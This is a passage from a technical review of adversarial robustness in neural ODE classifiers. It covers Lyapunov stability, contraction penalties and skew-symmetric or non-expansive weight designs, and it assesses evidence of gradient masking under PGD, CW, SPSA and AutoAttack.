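Training uses a version of LyaNet's loss and restricts the Lipschitz constants. At first it samples states from the whole space of probabilities, and later only from the correct region. The certificate for an image then takes three steps:

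1. Compute an upper bound on L_f by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices.
2. Evaluate the condition at a grid of states on the decision boundary. The grid consists of fractions with a common denominator N, chosen so that every boundary state has a grid point close by.
3. Verify that the condition also holds in a small neighbourhood of each grid point, using bounds on how much the velocity can vary there. Together, the neighbourhoods cover the whole boundary.

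With three classes, the boundary of one class's region consists of two line segments, and N = 12 gives a grid of only five points. With ten classes, the boundary has eight dimensions, so a fine grid needs far more points. No step requires solving the differential equation.

The radii in the MNIST results above (95.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.1 and 81.7% at radius 0.2) are Euclidean lengths, so the guarantees cover much smaller changes than attacks that can change every pixel by up to the same amount. No other method in this section has a comparable computed guarantee. *FI-ODE* also certifies a controller that balances a simulated Segway, using a learned quadratic function in place of V.

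### Stability can erase the differences between classes

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that Lyapunov stability alone does not make a classifier robust. If an equation has a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory, the features of all classes converge to the same point. Two of them, Kang and Song, had led the work on SODEF, and they point out that SODEF uses a fixed classifier because of this problem.

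Their example is the equation

dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −5x₂.

This equation is even contracting, at rate 1. Suppose a classifier assigns a state to class 1 if x₂ > x₁ and to class 2 otherwise. At time 0, an input at (0, 1) and a perturbed copy at (0.01, 1) are both well inside class 1. By time 2, the original has moved to about (0, 0.00005) and the copy to about (0.0014, 0.00005), so the classifier assigns the copy to class 2. The perturbation has shrunk about 7-fold, but the original's x₂ − x₁, which determines its class, has shrunk about 22,000-fold.

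This example shows that even a contracting equation can make a classifier less robust, if it shrinks the margin faster than it shrinks the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues go too far in claiming that such a misclassification eventually happens with any linear classifier, because the output of one that uses only the sign of x₂ would never change here.

Their alternative borrows from physics. Each state consists of positions q and momenta p, and a neural network computes an energy H(q, p). The equations are

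dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The two contributions to the change in the energy H cancel along any trajectory, so H stays constant. States with different energies can therefore never converge to the same point. A variant called HANG-quad adds conditions on H that make some equilibria Lyapunov stable.

Zhao and colleagues tested these models on classifying the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The attacker inserts new nodes, which it designs by attacking a substitute model. GRAND, a model based on heat diffusion, is Lyapunov stable under suitable conditions, but its accuracy on the Cora citation network fell from 87.5% to 39.7% under an attack in which the new nodes' features were chosen with PGD. A conventional graph network fell from 88.3% to 35.8%, and the basic energy-conserving model fell only from 87.1% to 78.4%. HANG-quad's accuracy barely changed, from 79.7%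 to 79.1%, but on clean data it was about 8 points less accurate than GRAND.

Conservation of energy cannot fully explain these large differences. For example, the energy H = 10qp gives dq/dt = 10q and dp/dt = −10p. H stays constant along every trajectory, but a perturbation to q, the part of the state that the classifier uses, grows 22,000-fold by time 1.

### Matching regions of attraction to decision regions

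In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) attribute the weaknesses of earlier methods to regions of attraction that need not match the regions the classifier assigns to each class. This applies whether a method imposes stability on a region fixed in advance, makes the whole space converge to one equilibrium, or, like SODEF, gives each training image its own equilibrium. Their criticism includes FxTS-Net, which all three had worked on.

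In dx/dt = x − x³, for example, the regions of attraction of −1 and +1 meet at 0. Suppose a separate classifier reads the state at T = 1 and chooses the positive class if the state exceeds 0.5. Only inputs above about 0.21 reach 0.5 by then. An input of 0.21 is well inside the region of attraction of +1, but a tiny perturbation can change its class. Proving that the perturbed trajectory still converges to +1 therefore doesn't show that its class is unchanged.

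Zubov-Net replaces the linear classifier with Lyapunov functions. Each class i has an equilibrium cᵢ and a learned convex function Vᵢ that is zero at cᵢ and positive elsewhere. The model computes Wᵢ = 1 − exp(−Vᵢ) at the final state and predicts the class with the smallest Wᵢ. The set where Wᵢ < 1 is the prescribed region of attraction, and training has to make the true region of attraction match it.

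For this they use a theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function usually proves convergence only for part of a region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes the whole of it. Let W be a continuous function that is 0 at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and tends to 1 at the edge of the set where W < 1. That set is exactly the region of attraction if and only if, inside it,

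dW/dt = −Φ(1 − W)

for some continuous function Φ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

To see why, follow 1 − W along a trajectory that converges to the equilibrium. It grows at the relative rate Φ and ends at 1, so its initial value is exp(−∫Φ dt), with the integral running over all future time. Near the edge of the region, trajectories take ever longer to arrive, the integral tends to infinity and W tends to 1. For the equilibrium at +1 of dx/dt = x − x³, one solution is

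W(x) = 1 − x e^((1 − x²)/2), with Φ(x) = (1 − x²)².

This W is below 1 for every positive x and equals 1 at x = 0, so it recovers the entire region of attraction. The function (x − 1)² used earlier covered only the inputs between 0 and 2.

Zubov-Net turns the equation into a consistency loss, the squared error

(∇Wᵢ · f + Φ(1 − Wᵢ))².

Training evaluates the stability condition along the trajectories and at nearby states where a gradient search finds large violations. A classification loss pulls the final state towards the right equilibrium, and a separation loss raises the other classes' functions on the boundary of each class's region. An ordinary linear classifier adds a training signal but isn't used for the final prediction.

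If the consistency loss is exactly zero, Luo and colleagues prove that the prescribed and true regions coincide, that regions of different classes do not overlap, and that the model's answer withstands every perturbation of the image shorter than

ε\* = (1 − W_y(z)) / (L_φ L_W).

Here z is the feature vector of a correctly classified image, and L_φ and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W_y. A shorter perturbation cannot raise W_y to 1, so the features stay in the correct region.

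With two or more classes, the consistency loss can never be exactly zero. A learned Vᵢ is finite at every state, so Wᵢ is below 1 everywhere and each class's region, taken literally, is the whole space. But a trajectory cannot converge to the equilibria of two classes. The loss can come close to zero if each Vᵢ is very large near the other classes' equilibria, which the separation loss encourages. Because the loss is never exactly zero, the radius ε\* is a guide to what training should achieve rather than a certificate for the trained network.

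Luo and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and used PGD with 10 steps, each an eighth of the allowed change. The table compares Zubov-Net with an ordinary neural ODE that has the same type of feature extractor.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Neural ODE | 97.11% | 70.48% | 70.05% |
| | Zubov-Net | 97.36% | 72.83% | 72.58% |
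| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE | 91.45% | 52.79% | 52.23% |
| | Zubov-Net | 91.29% | 59.94% | 59.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neural ODE | 70.81% | 20.97% | 20.62% |
| | Zubov-Net | 71.54% | 22.33% | 22.14% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | Neural ODE | 52.15% | 11.87% | 11.36% |
| | Zubov-Net | 53.65% | 13.52% | 13.04% |

Zubov-Net keeps its clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it also does better on images with random noise, blur or altered contrast, averaging 78.6% compared with 74.4%. The PGD results are less convincing because doubling the allowed change hardly lowers accuracy, when it should make the attack much stronger. On CIFAR-10, even the single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD, reducing Zubov-Net's accuracy to 56.8% at 8/255. PGD probably missed many harmful perturbations. Under AutoAttack with changes of up to 16/255, Zubov-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.8%, compared with 4.3% for LyaNet. The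 best of three methods that train on adversarial images reached 25.1%, and combining Zubov-Net with one of them gave 25.8%.

Tests of individual components give some support to the diagnosis of a mismatch. On CIFAR-10, removing the consistency loss lowered average accuracy over ten types of noise and attack from 67.1% to 65.7%. In another test, without the separation loss, Luo and colleagues replaced Zubov's equation with an inequality that lets W fall faster. W then fell about twice as fast along trajectories, which is stronger stability by the usual standard, but average accuracy under perturbation dropped from 65.7% to 64.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 89.8%.

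## How can training limit the growth of the distance between nearby inputs?

Training can aim to stop nearby trajectories from moving apart, wherever they are heading, instead of steering inputs towards equilibria. One way is to give the weights a form that should prevent expansion from the start. Another is to reduce the expansion of an ordinary neural ODE, either by correcting the weights after training or by adding a penalty to the loss.

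### Skew-symmetric weights

A matrix S is skew-symmetric if Sᵀ = −S, as in S = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. Then e · Se is zero for every vector e. If two trajectories of dx/dt = Sx differ by e, it follows that

d|e|²/dt = 2e · Se = 0,

so the equation rotates the space and preserves all distances. Haber and Ruthotto build a network on this idea:

dx/dt = σ(½(K − Kᵀ − γI)x + b).

K can be any matrix, because K − Kᵀ is always skew-symmetric. The term −γI adds a little damping to offset the slight growth that Euler's method causes in rotations. If ½(K − Kᵀ) has eigenvalues ±iω and all activation slopes are 1, an Euler step of size h causes no growth when h(γ²/4 + ω²) ≤ γ. With ω = 1 and h = 0.1, a γ just above 0.1 is enough. Haber and Ruthotto warn that too much damping makes the learning problem ill-posed.

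The activation function spoils the preservation of distances. With D for the diagonal matrix of activation slopes, the Jacobian is DS instead of S. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks*, note that all eigenvalues of such a Jacobian are imaginary and treat this as sufficient for stability. They are right about the eigenvalues, since DS has the same ones as the skew-symmetric matrix D^(1/2) S D^(1/2). But if the slopes are 1 and 0.1, then

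DS = [[0, −1], [0.1, 0]],

and its symmetric part, [[0, −0.45], [−0.45, 0]], has eigenvalues 0.45 and −0.45. The logarithmic norm is therefore 0.45, and some distances grow.

If the slopes never changed, perturbations would move along ellipses, and (0, 1) would stop growing at about time 5, when it reached its greatest length, 3.16. But the slopes change as the state moves. If they swap to 0.1 and 1 at that moment, the perturbation grows by another factor of 3.16, and repeating the swaps multiplies it by ten about every 10 units of time. Biases that vary over time can produce these swaps even with constant weights.

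Chang and colleagues also propose a two-layer version, which splits the state into halves y and z:

dy/dt = K₁ᵀσ(K₁z + b₁), dz/dt = −K₂ᵀσ(K₂y + b₂).

Its Jacobian is [[0, P], [−Q, 0]], with P = K₁ᵀD₁K₁ and Q = K₂ᵀD₂K₂. The eigenvalues are again imaginary, but distances can grow whenever P and Q differ. For example, if each half has one feature, with P = 1 and Q = 0.1, the logarithmic norm is again 0.45.

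### The gap in SONet's proof

SONet, the model of Huang and colleagues, also has a state with two parts:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz), dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx).

Apart from the damping γ, the combined weight matrix is skew-symmetric. Haber and Ruthotto had proposed the undamped form. W does not need to be square, so the output z can have a different number of features from the input x.

Huang and colleagues state as a theorem that if σ is strictly increasing and γ is small and positive, then for every tolerance there is a radius such that any two inputs within that radius of each other have outputs within that tolerance of each other, whatever the end time. In their proof, they show that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts, and conclude from this that the length of the state vector never increases.

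That step is invalid. For example, SONet with one feature in each part, W = 1, tanh activations and no damping gives dx/dt = tanh(Sx), where S is the rotation matrix from above. A trajectory that starts at (1.82, 1.82), which is 2.58 from the origin, reaches (0, 3) by about time 1.9. A small enough γ hardly changes this. Even if the step were valid, it would only limit how far one trajectory gets from the origin, whereas the theorem is about the distance between two trajectories.

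An energy function can repair part of the argument. Let M = S − γI be the combined weight matrix, with constant weights and no biases, and let u = Mx, where x now stands for the whole state. For tanh, define

E = Σᵢ ln cosh(uᵢ).

The derivative of ln cosh is tanh, so along a trajectory

dE/dt = tanh(u) · M tanh(u) = −γ|tanh(u)|².

The skew-symmetric part of M does not change E. If γ > 0, E is a Lyapunov function, and because ln cosh grows without limit, every trajectory converges to the origin. If γ = 0 and S is invertible, E stays constant and the origin is still Lyapunov stable.

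With damping, the theorem's conclusion then holds for each input. Two trajectories that both converge to the origin end up close together, and continuous dependence keeps trajectories from nearby inputs close for the finite time before that. The argument requires an activation that is zero at zero, but the theorem as stated also allows the sigmoid, which immediately moves a state at the origin away from it.

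The energy function gives no useful limit on how far two trajectories separate in the meantime. Without damping, the trajectories from the inputs (0, 3) and (0, 3.1) circle the origin forever, but the first takes about 14.8 units of time per revolution and the second about 15.2. The gap between them grows about fourfold after one revolution, and after 19 revolutions they are on opposite sides of the origin. Huang and colleagues attribute the robustness they measured mainly to gradient masking by adaptive solvers.

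### Weights that cannot push trajectories apart

A different structure does give the guarantee:

dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b).

Its Jacobian is −AᵀDA. For any perturbation v,

v · (−AᵀDA)v = −Σᵢ Dᵢᵢ(Av)ᵢ² ≤ 0,

because the activation slopes Dᵢᵢ are never negative. The logarithmic norm is therefore at most zero at every state, and no distance ever grows. In the skew-symmetric network, unequal slopes destroy the symmetry that preserves distances. Here the slopes sit between Aᵀ and A, so the Jacobian stays symmetric whatever their values.

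The argument does not require σ to be differentiable, so it also covers ReLU. Sherry and colleagues point out that the right-hand side is minus the gradient of a convex function, the sum of ψ((Ax + b)ᵢ) over all coordinates i, where ψ is an antiderivative of σ.

A network that takes Euler steps also needs a limit on the step size. Let x and y be two states, and let

w = A(x − y) and s = σ(Ax + b) − σ(Ay + b).

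If the slopes of σ lie between 0 and L, each coordinate of s is the matching coordinate of w times a number between 0 and L. It follows that w · s ≥ |s|²/L. One step turns the difference x − y into x − y − hAᵀs, whose squared length is

|x − y|² − 2h w · s + h²|Aᵀs|² ≤ |x − y|² − h|s|²(2/L − h‖A‖²).

The distance cannot grow if h‖A‖²L ≤ 2. This condition comes from applying Ehrhardt and colleagues' limit for convex gradient flows to these layers. It constrains each layer separately, so the weights can change abruptly from one layer to the next.

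To enforce the limit, Sherry and colleagues track ‖A‖ during training by repeatedly multiplying a vector by A and Aᵀ. If a layer exceeds the limit, they divide its time step into smaller ones instead of shrinking its weights. For example, a layer with h = 1, L = 1 and ‖A‖² = 5 takes three steps of 1/3. The network becomes deeper as its weights grow, but the number of parameters stays the same.

They compared this design with an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, using a 100-step PGD attack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, the non-expansive network classified 23.4% of images correctly, compared with 14.2% for the ResNet and 30.4% for the same ResNet with adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.2%, about 6 points below both ResNets. The ResNets had almost twice as many parameters, because the non-expansive layers use A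 twice. The guarantee covers only the residual blocks, but the perturbation also passes through the final linear layer and the convolutions between blocks.

*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* relaxes the requirement by letting some layers expand distances. If contracting layers shrink distances at rate μ for a time t, and expanding layers with Lipschitz constant L run for a time s, together they multiply distances by at most e^(Ls − μt), so the block is non-expansive if Ls ≤ μt. For a contracting layer of the form −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), where the slope of σ is at least a, the rate μ is a times the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA. If A is orthogonal and L = 1, the condition becomes s ≤ at. With a = 0.1, the expanding layers can run for at most a tenth as long as the contracting ones.

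### Changing trained weights as little as possible

De Marinis and colleagues allow some expansion because they expect that forbidding it would reduce accuracy. They start with an ordinary trained equation, dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), whose largest logarithmic norm, max μ₂(DA), is too high. The maximum is taken over all diagonal matrices D of permitted slopes of σ. They then look for the smallest change Δ to A that lowers this maximum to a target δ, measuring Δ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

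If all slopes equal 1, we can calculate the required change to the matrix by hand. The matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has logarithmic norm 4. To reduce this norm to 1, we only need to lower the eigenvalue of the symmetric part that belongs to the direction (1, 1). Subtracting 1.5 from every entry does this, and the change has Frobenius norm 3. The bound on amplification by time 1 then falls from 54.6 to 2.7. Subtracting 3 times the identity matrix would also reduce the logarithmic norm to 1, but that change has Frobenius norm 4.2, and with 64 features its norm would be 24.

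When the slopes vary, correcting A for the worst combination of slopes can make another combination the worst, so De Marinis and colleagues use a two-level search. They write the change to A as Δ = εE, where ε is the size of the change and E has Frobenius norm 1.

The inner level keeps ε fixed and looks for the best direction E. It minimises

½ Σᵢ max{0, λᵢ − δ}²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of D(A + εE) and D holds the current worst slopes. An eigenvalue with unit eigenvector v changes at the rate ε v · DĖv when E changes at the rate Ė. The gradient with respect to E is therefore, up to the factor ε, the sum of the matrices (Dv)vᵀ, each weighted by how far its eigenvalue exceeds δ. The algorithm follows the negative gradient in small steps, keeps the norm of E at 1 and updates the worst slopes as it goes.

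The outer level uses Newton's method to search for the smallest ε at which the inner minimum reaches zero. Each iteration here roughly halves the remaining error. The problem is not convex, so the search may miss the smallest possible change.

The correction comes between two rounds of training:

1. Train the whole model normally.
2. Replace A by the corrected matrix and freeze it.
3. Train the other parameters again, with the norms of the outer layers held fixed.

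This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Finding the correction takes a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 one.

The table gives accuracy under the strongest FGSM attack that De Marinis and colleagues used on each dataset. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One column gives results for a simpler correction by a multiple of the identity matrix, and the last column gives results for a correction that can change only the diagonal of A.

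| Dataset | Change per pixel | Ordinary neural ODE | Multiple of identity | Smallest change | Smallest diagonal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 6.2% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.06 | 10.9% | 46.0% | 44.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 32.1% | 43.3% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| SVHN | 0.012 | 28.2% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% |

All the corrections help considerably, but it is less clear that keeping the change small matters. A diagonal correction can't be smaller than the smallest unrestricted one, yet it did 9 points better on FashionMNIST. Some of the gain may come from the second round of training, which also constrains the outer layers.

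On clean images, the model with the smallest change was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on all four datasets. But De Marinis and colleagues chose δ by cross-validation separately for each attack strength, so the clean and attacked results may come from different models. A real defender wouldn't know the attack strength in advance. The attacks were also weak. They took a single step, and their largest perturbation on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the usual 8/255.

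### A penalty for failing to contract

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, add a penalty during training instead. For each training image and each time step, the penalty is

max{0, ρ + 2μ₂(J)},

where J is the Jacobian at the current state. It is zero if the logarithmic norm is at most −ρ/2. Zakwan and colleagues call ρ the contraction rate, but their condition makes squared distances shrink at rate ρ, so distances themselves shrink at rate ρ/2. The penalty also checks only states that the training images visit, so at best it makes the equation contract near those trajectories.

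Computing all these Jacobians is expensive, so Zakwan and colleagues derive a condition on the weights alone. For dx/dt = σ(Wx + b) with slopes between m and 1, the equation contracts everywhere if, for every i,

−2mWᵢᵢ > ρ + Σ_{j≠i} (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|).

This follows from Gershgorin's theorem, by which a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. With their values m = 0.1 and ρ = 2, the condition is strict enough to require every diagonal weight to be below −10 even if all the others are zero. The condition also adds |Wᵢⱼ| and |Wⱼᵢ|, so it counts rotation as heavily as stretching.

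For a convolutional layer, W is a huge matrix, but its entries all come from a few small filters. Each diagonal entry of W is the central weight of a filter that maps a channel to itself. The absolute values of the weights in the filters into and out of that channel bound the sums of the other entries. The final penalty therefore depends only on the filters. It pushes those central weights to be strongly negative and the other weights to be small in magnitude.

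Zakwan and colleagues trained each model ten times. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations for the altered images. Salt-and-pepper noise corrupts 30% of the pixels, the Gaussian noise has standard deviation 0.2, and PGD changes each pixel by up to 0.03.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98 | 45 ± 21 | 42 ± 8 | 36 ± 11 |
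| | With penalty | 98 | 79 ± 8 | 48 ± 8 | 66 ± 4 |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 88 | 47 ± 4 | 38 ± 5 | 11 ± 1 |
| | With penalty | 88 | 72 ± 2 | 42 ± 5 | 26 ± 2 |

The guaranteed contraction cannot explain gains this large. With ρ = 2 and an end time of only T = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that distances shrink by about 10%, and training need not satisfy its condition exactly. On MNIST, average accuracy hardly changed as ρ varied from 0.1 to 15. The penalty may help mainly by preventing the strong expansion that ordinary training allows. Alternatively, the actual contraction may be much stronger than the theorem guarantees. For example, with a diagonal weight of −10 and an activation slope of 1, differences shrink by 63% in the same time.

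To test for gradient masking, Zakwan and colleagues built perturbations against the ordinary MNIST model and applied them to the model with the penalty. With PGD at 0.03, the penalised model's accuracy was 89.3% under these transferred attacks and 64.9% under direct ones. The model's gradients therefore help an attacker, which is evidence against severe masking, though a stronger direct attack could lower the 64.9%.

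### A penalty on early growth

The penalty of Kuehn and Wöhrer is based on finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which in their models peak along the boundary between the classes. It is a multiple of the average, over the training inputs, of

max{λ(T₁), 0.05},

where λ(T₁) is the largest exponent from time 0 to time T₁. Exponents below 0.05 have no effect, so the penalty discourages strong growth without demanding contraction.

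The penalty achieved little when T₁ was equal to the full time of 10. In the model with constant weights, the exponents fell by similar amounts almost everywhere and the trajectories became shorter, but the final layer, which the penalty does not cover, compensated, so the predictions stayed almost the same.

Stopping at T₁ = 2 worked better. Kuehn and Wöhrer had noticed that this model first straightens the curved boundary between the classes and later moves the classes further apart, and that the distance between nearby inputs grows fastest in the first stage. The early penalty removed the ridge of large exponents around the origin and widened the band of inputs that the model classifies with low confidence. The model still separated the two classes. In their second model, which switches between five sets of weights, T₁ = 6 had a similar effect.

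Early exponents can also show growth that later contraction hides. In the earlier example of dx/dt = x − x³, the exponent at the input 0.1 is +0.91 up to time 1 but −0.62 up to time 5, so only a penalty on the exponent up to time 1 would act on this input.

A shorter interval also saves computation. Training has to differentiate the exponent, which is itself built from derivatives of the flow, and according to Kuehn and Wöhrer the computation this takes is proportional to the square of T₁. The penalty up to time 2 should therefore take about 4% as much computation as the penalty up to time 10, and the one up to time 6 about 36%.

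Kuehn and Wöhrer use only the two half-moons of points in the plane for these demonstrations, and leave images to future work. They infer better robustness from plots of exponents and confidence, without measuring accuracy under attack. A wider band of low confidence makes confident mistakes near the boundary rarer, and may make attacks easier to detect. But a perturbation of the same length still changes the predicted class unless the boundary moves away from the data.

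## Do the reported robustness gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of the reported gains were measured with attacks that follow the gradient of the model's own loss. Such attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is far too high if the gradient is uninformative. Researchers have also tested two stable designs, SONet and SODEF, with other kinds of attack. SONet lost most of its apparent robustness, and SODEF was slightly less robust than the network it was meant to improve.

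### Early comparisons with convolutional networks

Yan and colleagues compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks in 2019. The two models in each pair had the same feature extractor and final classifier, with an ODE block between them in one model and residual blocks in the other. Both models had about 140,000 parameters for MNIST and about 280,000 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Yan and colleagues trained every model three times with different random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on images that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

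| Training images | Attack | Convolutional network | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| Clean | SVHN, FGSM, 8/255 | 5.4% | 30.9% |
| Clean | ImageNet subset, FGSM, 8/255 | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Clean and noisy | MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Clean and noisy | SVHN, PGD, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| Clean and noisy | ImageNet subset, PGD, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

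The neural ODE did better in every row, though on the ImageNet subset its lead under PGD is no larger than the variation between training runs. But the attacks were weak. FGSM takes a single step, and Yan and colleagues ran PGD on colour images only up to a distance of 5/255, below the usual 8/255. For the SVHN neural ODE trained with noise, switching from FGSM to PGD at the same distance lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 27.2%.

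Another of their experiments shows that FGSM can greatly overstate robustness. After they trained MNIST models on FGSM examples, the convolutional network classified 98.4% of images correctly under FGSM with changes of up to 0.3, but only 5.3% under PGD with the same limit. The ordinary neural ODE reached 12.3% under PGD, and TisODE, their version with a penalty on late movement, reached 78.9%. This is by far TisODE's largest gain, but they didn't check it with a gradient-free attack.

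Much of the neural ODE's lead came from extra computation. In the main comparison, the ODE block evaluated its layers ten times per image, while the convolutional network evaluated each layer once. Yan and colleagues also compared a neural ODE that takes 20 Euler steps with a residual network that applies one block 20 times with the same weights. These two models differ mainly in step size, which is 0.05 for the neural ODE and 1 for the residual network. Against the residual network, the neural ODE's lead under FGSM on MNIST shrank from 20 points to 6 at a perturbation size of 0.15, and from 18 to 4 at 0.3.

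Hardly any robustness remained when Kang and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 models with AutoAttack, using perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. A network without an ODE block classified 0.0% of images correctly, an ordinary neural ODE 1.3% and TisODE 4.1%. Even so, Luo and colleagues began their 2025 paper on Zubov-Net by crediting neural ODEs with "intrinsic robustness".

### Gradient masking in SONet

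Gradient masking occurs when the gradient that PGD follows is close to zero or points in a useless direction. The attack then makes little progress, and the model keeps its accuracy even though images that would fool it exist within the allowed distance. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists three causes that Athalye and colleagues identified in 2018: shattered gradients (missing or incorrect ones), random gradients, and gradients that vanish or explode.

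SONet has skew-symmetric weights that are meant to keep distances from growing. Huang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. They also tested SOBlock, a ResNet with a block of this kind as its first layer only. Under a 20-step PGD attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.031 (about 8/255), SOBlock classified 62.35% of images correctly. A ResNet of similar design reached 45.24% with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and was 15 points less accurate on clean images.

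Huang and colleagues then tried other attacks. CW, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also follows gradients, but it works on the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. SPSA changes the image slightly in random directions and uses the resulting scores to estimate which way to move, so it needs no gradients.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
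|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

A model's robust accuracy is at most its accuracy under the most damaging attack, so it is at most 11.2% for SONet and zero for SOBlock. SPSA uses less information than PGD, so it should do less damage. It does less against the TRADES model, but far more against SONet and SOBlock.

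Huang and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to adaptive solvers, whose step sizes depend on the input. In one neural ODE, the solver took two steps, and the start of the second moved from 0.262 to 0.244 during a 1,000-step attack. They argue that such shifts disturb the gradients PGD uses. In a larger SOBlock model, replacing the adaptive solver with Euler's method or a fixed-step Runge–Kutta method lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 71.2% to 0%. Accuracy also fell from 42.7% to 0% in an ordinary neural ODE, so the effect does not depend on SOBlock's skew-symmetric weights.

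The evidence for masking is strong, but the evidence that adaptive steps cause it is weaker. Huang and colleagues trained the fixed-step models separately, with a step size of 1. With that step size, Euler's method turns the ODE block into an ordinary residual layer, and we would expect PGD to defeat a ResNet that has had no adversarial training. A cleaner test would keep the adaptive model's weights, compute the gradients with small fixed steps, and try the resulting images on the original model.

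CW computes gradients through the same adaptive solver as PGD, so its success suggests another cause for PGD's weaker results. PGD used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the model is very confident. With two classes whose scores differ by 20, the cross-entropy gradient is about two billionths the size of the score gap's gradient, so small numerical errors can outweigh it. CW avoids this problem by using the score gap as its loss.

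Neither explanation accounts for the results of Yan and colleagues, who used fixed steps and still found neural ODEs more robust than convolutional networks under weak attacks.

### Did SODEF remove the perturbation or the gradient?

On CIFAR-100, most of SODEF's improvement with a later end time T came between T = 6 and T = 8, where its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.33% to 78.80%. Kang and colleagues also report results for each of the four component attacks, again with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. These results help to tell whether the perturbations decayed or only the gradients did.

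| Attack | CIFAR-100, T = 6 | CIFAR-100, T = 8 | CIFAR-10, T = 6 | CIFAR-10, T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.00% | 88.00% | 95.00% | 95.10% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.67% | 85.33% | 12.59% | 92.41% |
| APGD, score differences | 26.00% | 86.90% | 11.58% | 92.19% |
| FAB | 87.70% | 86.55% | 95.00% | 95.10% |
| Square (gradient-free) | 87.20% | 86.33% | 80.62% | 80.86% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 4.33% | 78.80% | 4.52% | 80.16% |

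APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The whole improvement at T = 8 comes from the two APGD attacks, which suddenly stop working. FAB and Square did little damage to the CIFAR-100 model even at T = 6, when the four attacks together fooled it on 84% of all images. On CIFAR-10, FAB fooled the model on no images at T = 6, although harmful perturbations existed for more than 90% of them. That FAB and Square also failed at T = 8 is therefore poor evidence that the perturbations had become harmless.

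On CIFAR-10 at T = 8, Square lowered accuracy more than either APGD attack did. As with SONet, a gradient-free attack was stronger than gradient-based ones. One of the APGD attacks uses a loss based on differences between class scores, as CW does, so an overconfident cross-entropy loss cannot fully explain the result here.

Contraction can shrink the gradient that an attacker relies on. The Jacobian of the flow map, Y(T), turns a small feature perturbation v into Y(T)v. The attacker computes the loss gradient with respect to the features by multiplying the gradient at the final state by the transpose, Y(T)ᵀ. The two matrices have the same singular values, so an ODE block that shrinks all small perturbations a million-fold also shrinks the gradient at least a million-fold. A tiny gradient therefore doesn't show whether the defence works or only makes adversarial examples harder for gradient-based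 attacks to find.

In the earlier example of dx/dt = x − x³, where the output's sign represents the class, changing the input from 0.1 to −0.01 changes the class at any T. But the derivative of the output at the input 0.1 falls from about 2.5 at T = 1 to about 0.000002 at T = 10. Running the equation for longer therefore removes most of the gradient without making the input any harder to misclassify. In one dimension, the sign of even a tiny gradient still gives the right direction for an attack, but with thousands of pixels, rounding and solver errors can make the direction wrong.

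A later end time can make a real improvement to robustness if the classifier's threshold lies inside a region of attraction, because more of the region then reaches the correct side. The jump between T = 6 and T = 8 may therefore be partly real. To find out how much of it is, we need attacks that do not rely on gradients through the whole flow.

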